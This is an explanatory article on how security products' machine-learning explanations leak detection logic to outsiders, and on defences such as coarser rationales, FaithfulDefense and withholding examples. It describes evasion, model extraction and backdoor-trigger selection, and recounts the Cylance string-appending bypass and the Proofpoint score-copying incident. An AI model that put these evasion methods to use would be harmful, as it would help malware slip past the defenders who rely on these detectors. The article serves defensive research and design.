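# Hardening and rationing the explanations that security products expose

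## What security products explain, and what outsiders can do with it

Malware scanners, network intrusion detectors and email filters sort what reaches a computer into harmful and harmless. Many do part of the sorting with machine learning. A program called a model learns from many labelled examples which traits go with malicious material, then scores new material by its traits. A verdict alone gives a security analyst little to work with, so vendors often attach a reason, which may be a list of suspicious traits, a category such as phishing, or a paragraph of prose.

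The reasons a security product gives for its decisions can also reach people outside the organisation it protects. An outsider who collects enough of them can work out how the detector decides, and an attacker who prepares the file being examined can sometimes shape the reason an analyst reads. Withholding all reasons would also deprive the analyst of them, so vendors and researchers have looked for compromises: coarser explanations, deliberate noise, limits on requests, and explanation methods that an attacker cannot easily disturb.

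### From a file to a verdict

A model works on numbers, so a security product first converts whatever it examines into a fixed list of them, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete method for turning a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. Some give the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, and the entropy, a measure of disorder that is high in compressed or encrypted data. Others record matches with 76 strings or string patterns, or copy values from the headers that Windows reads when it loads the program. Others describe the digital signature, including the gap between the certificate's date and the compilation date. Another 88 track the errors and warnings that a parsing tool raises on malformed files, because packed malware, whose real code stays compressed or encrypted until the program runs, often parses badly.

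To train models on these lists, Joyce and colleagues gathered 3.2 million files through VirusTotal, a service that passes each submitted file to about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious when at least five unrelated products detected it, and benign when none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after the first submission. A model trained on these labels maps a file's features to a single score. The operator sets the threshold that turns this score into a verdict, trading missed malware against false alarms.

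An intrusion detector can treat a network flow in the same way. A flow is the record of one exchange of data between two machines, and its features include duration, port number and the number of bytes sent each way.

The most transparent example is Apache SpamAssassin, a free spam filter. According to its manual page, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, each test that a message matches adds or subtracts points, and the filter treats the message as spam once the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. The manual calls that setting aggressive and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. The filter writes the total, the threshold and the names of the matching tests into the message header. The sample header in Apache SpamAssassin's *What does X-Spam-Status mean* shows a score of 21.6, a threshold of 4.0 and the names of fifteen tests.

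### Where the reasons appear

Analysts at a company usually see a security product's explanations in a console. Sophos' *Process details* documents one in which a machine-learning panel compares a file's imported functions, notable strings, compiler and packer with those of millions of known good and known bad files, so that the analyst can judge how suspicious each attribute is. The console also lists the known files with the most similar code. Only customers with the vendor's XDR product (extended detection and response, a tier for investigation teams) get this detail.

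A scanning service has a much wider readership. According to VirusTotal's *Reports*, a file report shows what each antivirus engine found and what the file did when the service ran it in an isolated test environment, but only Enterprise customers can see the strings inside the file. The engines' findings are often names. Joyce and colleagues give a fictitious example, TrojanDownloader:Win32/Nemucod!ml, which identifies a behaviour, a platform and a malware family without naming any features. Researchers use the term "category-level rationale" for a reason that names a kind of behaviour instead of features.

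VirusTotal also uses a large language model, in a feature called Code Insight, to write explanations of files. VirusTotal's *Uncovering a Colombian Malware Campaign with AI Code Analysis* (2025) describes two cases. In the first, three of 63 engines had flagged a Flash file that proved to be a game. Code Insight identified the obfuscated classes and encryption routines that made it look suspicious and explained why games contain them. In the second, no engine had flagged an SVG image, but Code Insight described a hidden script that displayed a fake Colombian court portal and dropped a malicious archive. A search of the stored explanations for "Colombian" turned up 44 such files. By 2026, VirusTotal (2026) was collecting explanations and judgments from several independent AI systems and experimenting with giving AI agents access to them. These explanations describe the file, so they reveal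 little about any engine's internal weights, but they do show a malware author which behaviours made the file look malicious.

Microsoft 365 records the reasons for its filtering decisions in the message headers. Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* lists codes for the category of threat, a spam confidence level, and three-digit codes for the outcome of sender authentication. Code 601, for instance, means that the sender claimed to write from the recipient's own organisation. The headers also contain undocumented fields intended for Microsoft's anti-spam team, which any recipient can view, including a spammer with a mailbox on the service.

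SpamAssassin's configuration files, stored on the customer's own mail server, list the name and points of every test. An administrator can have the software show the points for each test, or the words that counted most, in a message header. One format adds a word's "declassification distance", the number of further legitimate messages that would have to contain the word before it stopped counting as spammy. The stock rules ship with the software, so a spammer can read them without seeing a header. Only the customer's own adjustments and the word statistics learned from its mail remain private.

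These places differ mainly in who can see the explanations. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of 75 security studies, observes that analysts and attackers use explanations in similar ways but with opposite intent, and that some authors give explanations to analysts while also exposing them to attackers. Only 14% of the cases reviewed included a user study, so there was little evidence then on how much an analyst would miss if an explanation became coarser.

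### Attributions and a toy scanner

Much of the research studies attributions, which give more exact reasons than category codes do. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, that shows how far and in which direction that feature pushed the classifier's decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that most methods aim for numbers that add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for a reference input. An attribution's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model relied on.

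The best-known attribution is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a rule that game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. It shares out the gap between this input's score and the average score. One starts from the average score, reveals the input's features one at a time, and notes how the expected score moves at each step. The result depends on the order, so the SHAP value averages over all orders:

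φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected score given only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given choice of v, no other rule of this additive form meets three conditions: the numbers add up to the score, a feature marked as missing gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Exact calculation requires v for all 2ᵈ sets, which is infeasible for 2,568 features, so software estimates the values by sampling or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

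For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to weight × (value − average value). As an example, a toy scanner checks whether a Windows program sets an autorun key (so that it starts with the computer), is packed, starts a thread inside another program, is unsigned, has a graphical interface, and carries version information. The score is a fixed bias of −2.0 plus the weight of each trait the program has, and the scanner flags any file that scores above zero. The file in the table has the first four traits and lacks the last two.

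| Feature | Weight | Average value | This file | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorun key | +2.0 | 0.1 | yes | +1.80 |
| Packed | +1.5 | 0.3 | yes | +1.05 |
| Remote thread | +1.2 | 0.1 | yes | +1.08 |
| Unsigned | +0.8 | 0.5 | yes | +0.40 |
| Graphical interface | −0.9 | 0.6 | no | +0.54 |
| Version information | −1.6 | 0.7 | no | +1.12 |

The file scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 3.5. An average file scores −2.49, and the six SHAP values add up to the difference, 5.99. Lundberg and Lee's corollary for linear models uses the bias in place of the average score, so the sum balances only if every feature averages zero. The missing version information ranks second, ahead of the remote thread. Seven files in ten have version information, so its absence counts as a sign of malware, though an absence is a slightly odd reason for an analyst to read.

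The choice of reference can change an explanation substantially. If the reference were an empty file, with six answers of "no" and a score of −2.0, the attributions for the same file would be 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0 and 0. The missing version information would no longer appear in the explanation, and the four remaining numbers would be the scanner's weights. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs. When both inputs equal 1, a reference of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly and a reference of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second input, and neither answer is wrong. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

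### Leakage and manipulation

One of the two separate problems that explanations create is leakage, which is what an explanation reveals to an outsider about the model, its training data or the explained input. Leakage is almost total in the toy scanner. An outsider can take a feature's SHAP value when the feature is present and subtract its value when the feature is absent, which cancels the average m and leaves the weight w: w(1 − m) − w(0 − m) = w.

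Manipulation is a change to an input that makes its explanation misleading. The toy scanner resists it because each trait has the same weight in every file and exact SHAP values reflect that weight. This resistance isn't guaranteed in more complex models, and Sarpong and Commey cite attacks that produced arbitrary attributions while barely changing the prediction.

An attacker who exploits leakage has to read explanations, whereas one who manipulates them can mislead the reader, typically the analyst at the console, without seeing any. A defence against one problem may therefore do nothing about the other. Hiding explanations from the public does not stop a file crafted to produce a misleading explanation from deceiving the analyst. An explanation method so stable that no small change can disturb it would stop that file, but a stable and accurate explanation is just as useful to somebody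 copying the model. The research literature tends to divide along the same line. Nadeem and colleagues cover both the use of explanations in attacks and attacks on the explanations themselves, whereas *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) excludes manipulation unless it serves to extract private information or the model.

### What an attacker can want

Evasion means getting a malicious input past the detector. The toy file's explanation shows its author that adding a graphical interface and version information would cut the score from 3.5 to 1.0, and that the author would still have to remove one of the three heaviest traits.

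Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers. A good copy lets the attacker practice attacks without sending queries that the vendor can see.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Knowing which features carry the most weight helps the attacker choose the pattern. XRand randomises explanations to try to prevent this attack.

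Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. A malware author who learns that a sample was in the training data knows that the vendor has already collected it.

An attacker may want to recover the explained input itself, for example when a customer submits a confidential document and its explanation later leaks. Luo and colleagues tested this on commercial machine-learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM and reconstructed private input features from Shapley explanations. The reconstructed record need not have been in the training data, so protecting that data would not have helped.

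Oksuz and colleagues, who searched up to August 2026, found 25 studies that use explanations for extraction, membership inference or the reconstruction of inputs, 13 of which concern extraction. They list only one, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, as working on security data. Most of the others used images or ordinary tables, so it is largely unknown how far the results apply to malware features.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

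Oksuz and colleagues sort the studies by how the attacker gets the explanation. The right-hand column lists the closest examples among security products.

| Path | How the attacker gets the explanation | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released explanation | The product returns it to the person who sent the query | A scan report, or a header in the attacker's own mailbox |
| Attacker-derived explanation | The attacker computes it from the product's predictions or from a substitute model | A scanner that returns only verdicts or scores |
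| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation made for another user | An analyst's case report |
| Privileged access | The attacker reads quantities that normally stay with the model's developers | Debugging output from training |
| Released global artifact | The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model | SpamAssassin's rule files with their points |

Switching off the explanation feature closes only the path in the top row. Yan and colleagues tested an extraction attack called XaMEA against models that returned no explanations, and attackers who computed their own explanations kept part of the advantage. A cap on queries also doesn't help once a report has been stolen, because the thief sends no queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating such reports as sensitive data, with limits on who can access them and how long they are kept.

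They also object to calling an attack "black-box" whenever the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. Milli and colleagues studied a service that kept its parameters secret but returned gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals all the weights. A useful description of an attack therefore includes the attacker's goal and knowledge of the model, the form of the predictions, how the attacker receives explanations, any outside data, and the number of queries.

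### How much the explanation adds

An attack that succeeds with explanations might have succeeded without them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage as a difference:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of the attack A, and Q is the number of queries allowed. The product returns the prediction o and the explanation e, and K is whatever else the attacker knows. Everything except e must stay the same on both sides. If M measures an error, the sign flips.

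In the toy scanner, how much explanations help an outsider depends heavily on what else the product returns. If it prints exact scores, an outsider can work out the six weights and the bias from seven well-chosen files without any explanation. SHAP values cut the number to two, which saves effort but reveals nothing that the scores don't. If the product prints only "malicious" or "clean", one SHAP value gives far more information than a verdict, so explanations help much more.

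Few studies cleanly isolate marginal leakage, meaning what explanations give an attacker beyond what predictions already reveal. Yan and colleagues measured it for DTMEA, an extraction attack, by comparing copies trained on predictions alone with copies trained on predictions and attributions. The attributions raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on the harder CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues built a strong membership attack that combined attributions with a new way of querying the model. When they removed the attributions and kept the querying, the attack still clearly beat older ones, so only part of its success counts as marginal leakage.

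### Guarantees, measurements and adaptive attackers

Evidence that a defence works is either a guarantee or a measured result. A guarantee is a proof that holds for every attack within stated assumptions. For example, differential privacy guarantees that an output's probabilities barely change when one protected item changes, and a certificate guarantees that an output moves by no more than a stated amount for any input change within a stated limit. A measured result records how particular attacks fared in a particular experiment, so a defence with excellent results may still fail against a different attack.

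Training a model under differential privacy protects the individual records in its training data, and Patel and colleagues pointed out that an explanation computed only from the finished model cannot weaken that protection. The guarantee does not cover the file that a customer submits for explanation, and it does not stop an outsider from copying the model.

Measured results for a defence depend heavily on the attacker it was tested against. It is prudent to assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, because documentation, patents and the software on customers' machines tend to reveal how a defence works. Oksuz and colleagues note that researchers often test defences on explanations against a fixed attacker, who does not adjust to them. A real attacker could ask for the same noisy explanation many times and average the answers, or ignore the product's explanations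 and compute substitutes. MemGuard is a defence that distorts a model's confidence scores to mislead membership attacks, but it leaves attributions unchanged. Liu and colleagues used attributions as well when they attacked models protected by MemGuard, and their attacks still scored between 0.872 and 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

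## Showing less: scores, top-k lists and category labels

A vendor can reduce leakage by releasing less information, and several forms of answer lie between a full attribution and a bare verdict. Products often mix these forms. SpamAssassin prints a score next to a list of test names, and Microsoft 365 prints category codes next to a confidence level.

### The ladder of detail

An outsider who has the toy file's six SHAP values and knows each feature's average can recover the scanner's weights from that one file. Dividing a feature's SHAP value by the difference between the file's value for that feature and the feature's average gives its weight. For the autorun key, 1.80 / (1 − 0.1) = 2.0. For the missing version information, 1.12 / (0 − 0.7) = −1.6. The same calculation gives the other four weights. Anyone with a large collection of ordinary programs can estimate the averages.

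Rounding helps only a little. With one decimal place, the same division still gives every weight to within 0.08. With whole numbers, the weight of the unsigned trait comes out as zero and that of the graphical interface as −1.67 instead of −0.9, but the outsider still learns whether five of the six traits raise or lower the score.

A top-k rationale names only the k most influential features, without their scores. The top three for this file are the autorun key, the missing version information and the remote thread. Naming the missing version information is harmful because it shows the malware's author an easy way to make a file look benign. Malware may need its autorun key and remote thread to work, but any program can carry version information, which is only a few lines of text. The vendor could avoid this by measuring influence against an empty file instead of an average one and naming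 only the traits that raise the score. The list would then be autorun key, packed, remote thread. Putting the names in alphabetical order hides which matters most, but that barely hinders an attacker who only wants to know what to change.

A category-level rationale groups the features. The SHAP values for packing and the remote thread add up to 2.13 in the hiding-code category. Persistence totals 1.80, file identity (the missing signature and version information) 1.52, and interface 0.54. The scanner would print "hiding code", although the strongest single feature is the autorun key. The sums should stay private because if the same file came back unpacked, its hiding-code total would fall from 2.13 to 0.63, revealing the exact weight of packing. Even without its sum, a category name reveals the feature when the category contains only one, as persistence and interface do here.

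The score and the verdict rank below category labels in how much they show. The verdict reveals the least, but the score is ranked too low, because exact scores alone are enough to copy the toy scanner.

### How much one answer can carry

An answer that can take N different forms carries at most log₂ N bits of information. The table gives this maximum for a detector with 2,351 features, the number in the original EMBER dataset, which preceded EMBER2024.

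| Answer | For the toy file | Ceiling per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full attribution, 32 bits per number | 1.80, 1.05, 1.08, 0.40, 0.54, 1.12 | 75,232 bits |
| Attribution rounded to 21 levels | 1.8, 1.1, 1.1, 0.4, 0.5, 1.1 | about 10,300 bits |
| Ordered top-10 list | autorun key, missing version information, remote thread (top three) | about 112 bits |
| Unordered top-10 list | the same names in alphabetical order | about 90 bits |
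| One of 20 categories | hiding code | about 4.3 bits |
| Score in whole points, −1000 to +1000 | 3.5 | about 11 bits |
| Verdict | malicious | 1 bit |

The figure for the ordered list is the logarithm of 2,351 × 2,350 × … × 2,342. Real answers carry less information than the ceiling because a few features appear in a large share of lists, and a reader could have guessed them. The ceilings also don't measure usefulness, since a useful fact, such as that version information looks benign, can take only one bit to state. Replacing a top-10 list with a category still lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 26, but a vendor that also shows a fine-grained score loses much of that reduction.

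### Short lists add up

The ceiling applies to a single answer, but an outsider can collect many. Suppose 500 of a detector's features ever reach a top-10 list. Naming them all would take at least 50 lists, or about 340 if each list were a random draw. Real features appear unevenly, so the rare ones would take longer to surface, but an outsider can speed this up by choosing varied files.

Two lists are enough to reveal five of the toy scanner's six features. A second file, packed and unsigned but otherwise without any of the six traits, scores 0.3, and its top three are the missing version information, packing and the missing graphical interface. The sixth feature, the missing signature, can never appear on the list of a flagged file, because it has the smallest effect and any flagged file has at least three features with larger effects. It can appear if the scanner also explains its clean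 verdicts. For a signed program with version information, a graphical interface and none of the suspicious traits, the valid signature is the third most influential feature. The short list therefore hides the signature feature only if the scanner explains detections alone.

An attacker can learn which features matter without getting a better copy of the model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined Autolycus, an extraction attack by Oksuz and colleagues that uses explanations to choose its next query. It tested the attack on six datasets and five types of model, comparing the features that SHAP ranked highest with features picked at random. Copies made with the ranked features agreed with the original 0.16 percentage points less on average than copies made with random ones, a difference well within the noise. The ranking helped in some cases, by 9.8 points for one decision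 tree.

The feature ranges in LIME explanations had a much larger effect. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple model around one input and reports each feature with a range, such as a file size between two values. Magara and colleagues found that the ends of these ranges raised agreement by 6.66 points on average and by as much as 41. But by default, LIME takes the ranges from the quartiles of its background data, so they contain no information about the model, and an attacker with similar data can compute them without querying the service. Withholding them made little difference unless the attacker's data covered only a small share of the classes, in which case the service's ranges raised agreement by 5.4 points more than the attacker's own.

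These datasets had between 7 and 30 features, and the models returned full probabilities. In a malware detector with thousands of features, a randomly chosen feature would often be one the model barely uses, so a ranking may be more useful there.

### Two products that gave away scores

Two incidents from 2019 show what people can do with a score alone. Proofpoint's email filter for companies wrote spam scores into message headers. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published the scored datasets they had collected from it and the code for a copycat model trained on them. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the government's register of software flaws, listed the problem in March 2020. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could use insights from the copy to write malicious emails that score well.

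The scores reached outsiders through bounced mail. When Proofpoint passed on a message for an address that did not exist, the customer's own mail server could return it to the sender with the header still attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed the severity and rated it 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was an interim value from an older spam engine, MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block anything. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a batch of old scores would not describe it. The company changed its spam rules every five minutes. These points limit how long a copy stays useful, but they don't make the original score harder to copy.

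Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses before it reaches their servers, which prevents those bounces. It also let customers remove the header altogether, which it said did not affect the product's effectiveness. Customers mostly used the header as a diagnostic aid, to see scores in downstream systems, but it also reached senders because it travelled with the message.

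The other product, from the antivirus company Cylance, ran on the customer's machine. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber turned on detailed logging and found a score for each file, from about −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most benign. The log did not list any features. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, scored −852. The researchers mainly used the score to confirm that they had found the scoring component in the installed software, which gave the same file −0.852764.

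Everything else came from the installation, which contained the complete model. The model had about 7,000 features, many of which recorded whether particular text strings occurred in the file. Strings from one legitimate program raised a file's score so much that they could outweigh all the evidence of malice. Adding them to Mimikatz raised its score from −852 to 999, and it still worked. Skylight Cyber reported that the method succeeded with all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

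*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) reports that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. Cylance responded within days of the disclosure by adding checks for manipulated features, changing the model to detect features that carried too much weight, and removing the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features. In September, Skylight Cyber found that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

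Removing the score from the log would only have inconvenienced the researchers. Showing less protects a model that stays on the vendor's servers, but it does very little to protect one that ships to every customer.

### Reasons that are true but do not mark the boundary

FaithfulDefense makes an explanation more specific than necessary, whereas hiding details usually makes it vaguer. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents the method for decision sets, which are models made of rules. Each rule is a list of conditions, and the model gives a positive answer, such as "refuse the loan" or "malicious", when an input meets every condition of at least one rule.

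The toy scanner has rules of this kind. Any file that sets an autorun key, is packed and starts a remote thread scores at least 0.2, which is enough for a detection, even if the file is signed and has an interface and version information. An accurate explanation would list those three conditions and show an attacker exactly where the rule's boundary lies.

Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains all the conditions of some rule that the input meets. It may also contain other conditions that are true of the input. "Autorun key, packed, remote thread, no graphical interface" is faithful because the scanner flags every file that fits it. Zhong and colleagues defend the extra condition, "no graphical interface", by pointing out that the owner could split the original rule into one for files with an interface and one for files without, and the new model would give identical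 verdicts.

For each query, the defence works as follows:

1. If the answer is negative, it returns no explanation.
2. If an explanation that it has already released also fits this input, it returns that one again.
3. Otherwise it takes a rule that the input meets and looks at all the other conditions that are true of the input.
4. It adds a limited number of them, chosen so that as few training examples as possible fit the complete list.

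The toy file meets three conditions that the original rule doesn't include: it is unsigned, has no interface and has no version information. The defence has room to add two of these to the explanation and picks the last two because they are the rarest. If the traits are independent, 300 in every 100,000 files fit the original rule, but only 36 fit the released explanation. A reader learns the verdict for those 36 and can only guess about the other 264.

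Each added condition rules out some training examples, and the goal is to choose the additions that together rule out the most. This is the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a few sets that together contain as many items as possible. Solving it exactly can take a very long time in the worst case, so Zhong and colleagues offer both an exact solver and a greedy method. The greedy method adds the best remaining condition at each step and is guaranteed to rule out at least 63% as many examples as the optimal choice. It usually took less than 0.1 seconds.

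They tested the defence on three credit datasets, with 10,459, 1,000 and 480 applicants. Simulated attackers asked 2,000 questions each, using three strategies, and then trained copies. The defence could add up to three conditions. On all three datasets, its explanations covered fewer of the positive cases than either the plain rule or the rule with random additions. On the two larger datasets, the copies were also usually worse, and sometimes about as poor as copies made without explanations. On the smallest dataset, the advantage was less clear. The released explanations were never wrong on the test data, whereas LIME's, when read as rules, wrongly covered 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% of negative cases.

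After about 1,000 queries, one strategy sometimes produced slightly better copies against FaithfulDefense than against LIME, because an attacker can insert true rules directly into the copy. FaithfulDefense guarantees that the reasons are true but does not limit how much they leak, and Zhong and colleagues aim only to slow an attacker down.

The protection weakens as the toy scanner explains more files. A similar file that does have version information doesn't fit the first explanation, so it needs another, with the same three real conditions but different padding. An outsider who compares a few such explanations can pick out the real conditions, because only those appear in all of them. In a large model with many overlapping rules, an outsider could not easily tell which explanations belong together, so the protection would probably weaken more slowly.

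The experiments use no malware or email data, and many detectors are far from short lists of rules. An analyst who reads that a file was flagged for having no interface, when this did not affect the verdict, may look in the wrong place.

### Publishing examples

Some explanations consist of examples. Sophos' console comes close to this by listing the known files with the most similar code. *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies what happens when an organisation publishes examples with their outcomes and people use them to game the decision.

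Yan and Zhang assume that applicants want a positive answer and can alter their details by a limited amount. Applicants know what type of model the organisation uses, and they consider every model of that type that fits the published examples. They lie only if that would raise their estimated chance of success by more than some threshold. Since only applicants near the decision boundary can change their outcome, Yan and Zhang propose withholding the examples closest to it.

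In the simplest case, approval depends on one number between 0 and 1 with a secret cut-off of 0.5. If the organisation has published a refusal at 0.45 and an approval at 0.55, an applicant at 0.48 who claims to be at 0.53 raises the estimated chance of approval by 0.05 / 0.10, or 50 percentage points. If the nearest published cases are at 0.3 and 0.7, the same lie raises that chance by only 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5 points.

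Yan and Zhang proved that, under three conditions, withholding more examples never raises the best possible gain. The model must be linear with a boundary through the origin, the possible inputs must cover a whole sphere, and the applicants must consider all such models equally likely. The result can fail if any of these conditions isn't met. Withholding an example admits more candidate models, and if most of the added models agree with the real one, the applicant becomes more confident. For some linear models whose boundary does not pass through the origin, the gain never drops below one third however much the organisation hides.

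On real credit data, withholding examples generally helped, though unevenly. With a linear model, most of the benefit came from withholding the first few. With neural networks, the worst case stayed very high when applicants knew exactly how the organisation had trained its model.

A malware author also has an advantage over these applicants, who must decide whether to lie without trying it first. Anyone who can submit a file and read the verdict can find out whether it evades detection instead of estimating the odds.

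The same analysis rules out counterfactual explanations, which name a small change that would have reversed the decision. Such an answer is on the decision boundary by design, and the applicant's confidence rises to 100%. Oksuz and colleagues report supporting evidence from Kuppa and Le-Khac's study on security data, in which copies made with the help of counterfactuals beat copies made from predictions alone.

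### Summaries written by language models

A prose explanation has no fixed level of disclosure, because what it can reveal depends on the information the language model was given to write it.

In some systems, the explanation is mainly evidence about the incident. The system in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) runs queries over network records and has a language model summarise the results, with strict instructions not to invent anything. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) separates the model from the decision more strictly. Its software fixes the alert's severity and the response plan before calling the model, which only gives advice. Text produced this way reveals little about how a classifier weighs its features. It may still reveal something about the detection rules, since the records in the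 first system include the number, severity and message of each rule that fired.

Such text can describe the attack accurately without explaining the detection. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared models' explanations of correctly identified attacks with descriptions of what had happened, and average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. Those scores measure knowledge of the event, and as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues, a plausible reason does not show what produced a decision. The text can also be wrong about the event. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced errors.

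Other systems feed the classifier's reasoning to the model that writes the explanation. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) describes language models trained to turn a malware classifier's SHAP values into prose. Readers can collect feature names from such a summary just as they would from a top-k list. *AlertGuardian* (2026), built for alerts in large cloud systems, retrieves internal documents for the model, including explanations of the alert rules, so the text can reveal a rule's logic.

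When a language model itself makes the decision, designers can tie the explanation more closely to that decision. In *MARS* (2026), a language model makes claims about a file, and a fixed policy outside the model computes the malware score from each claim's category and severity. An analyst can recompute the score from the claims, although the claims may be wrong and may change between runs. A public report containing the claims, their severities and the score would also give outsiders worked examples of how the policy computes scores.

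*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a detector that explains each verdict with a second pass of the same model. The explanation quotes parts of the input word for word and adds risk-type tags that deliberately omit the detector's internal tables. To check faithfulness, the system classifies the quoted evidence alone and then the input without it. Each explanation also includes a counterfactual, one edit intended to reverse the verdict, which would undo much of the tags' concealment if an outsider saw it.

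If a vendor gives the writer everything, instructing it to keep the detection logic secret may not prevent leaks. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested this kind of instruction. They gave language models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared. Another model then had to match a word to one of two stories, where guessing would be right half the time. It succeeded in 64% to 79% of trials for five of the seven models that wrote stories. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models steered so far away that the avoidance was detectable.

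Format made a large difference. Short jokes leaked nothing, and five-paragraph essays leaked little or nothing for four of the five models tested on them. A secret word in a story is very different from a detection rule in an alert, so the percentages don't carry over. But it probably still follows that a summary meant for outsiders should come from a model that never received the rules or the attributions, and that a short fixed format is safer than free prose.

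## What analysts lose when explanations get coarser

When a vendor removes a detail to keep it from outsiders, the analyst who has to act on the alert loses it too. How much this matters depends on the analyst's job and on what the explanation was for. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and the results of the few experiments only partly match what the interviewees said.

### Triage, response and hunting

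A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, often around the clock. Most SOCs divide their analysts into three tiers. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the tiers with five log entries. Somebody at an outside address fails twice to log in to an employee's remote-access account and then succeeds. Within two minutes, two transfers, of 10 and 50 megabytes, pass between that address and a machine inside the network.

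A tier 1 analyst does triage, deciding quickly whether an employee mistyped a password or an intruder got in, and passes on a suspected intrusion. A tier 2 analyst responds to the incident by comparing records from other systems, checking whether the outside address belongs to a known campaign, and looking for other affected machines. A tier 3 analyst hunts for threats that the alerts missed, here by searching the inside machine for traces of the intruder, and then updates the detection rules and models.

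Analysts have little time to read during triage. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, of which analysts ignore 62%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where only about one alert in 10,000 was related to a real attack.

Many of the alarms that analysts dismiss are technically correct. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The interviewees said most false positives were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate cause. For example, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. Even a full attribution would not resolve such an alarm, because the detection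 is correct and the information needed to resolve it is in the company's own records.

Some explanations therefore help the analyst check whether the model flagged a file for a sensible reason, while others help the analyst understand the event. The toy scanner's SHAP values show why the file scored 3.5, but not which program the file injected its thread into or whether a second machine has the same file.

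### What practitioners say they want

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about four kinds of explanation. Ten mentioned using explanations to check the model, and nine to understand the event.

| Explanation | Example | Thought it helpful | Would use it to check the model | Would use it to understand the event |
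|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts a known attacker's server | 15 | 7 | 5 (counted together with object history) |
| Object history | The file appeared in earlier attacks | 16 | 2 | 5 (counted together with highlighted features) |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence | The model is 90% sure | 14 | 6 | 0 |

A confidence percentage helps with deciding what to do next, but nobody connected it with understanding the event, because it doesn't describe what happened. One manager would have staff investigate by hand whenever the model was less than 70% certain, and found a percentage easy to pass on to business colleagues. A researcher objected that a figure like 72% makes security people nervous, since they want a tool to be either right or wrong.

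Participants' preferences do not always conflict with secrecy. A developer said that similar examples from all over the world had confused people, and that examples from the customer's own environment worked better. Examples from the customer's environment also reveal less, because the customer already has the files.

These answers are mostly predictions, because only three of the 18 participants had come across highlighted features in a security tool and only seven had seen a confidence score. Two of the 18 were security analysts by job title, and seven were managers. Mink and colleagues do not claim that the numbers generalise.

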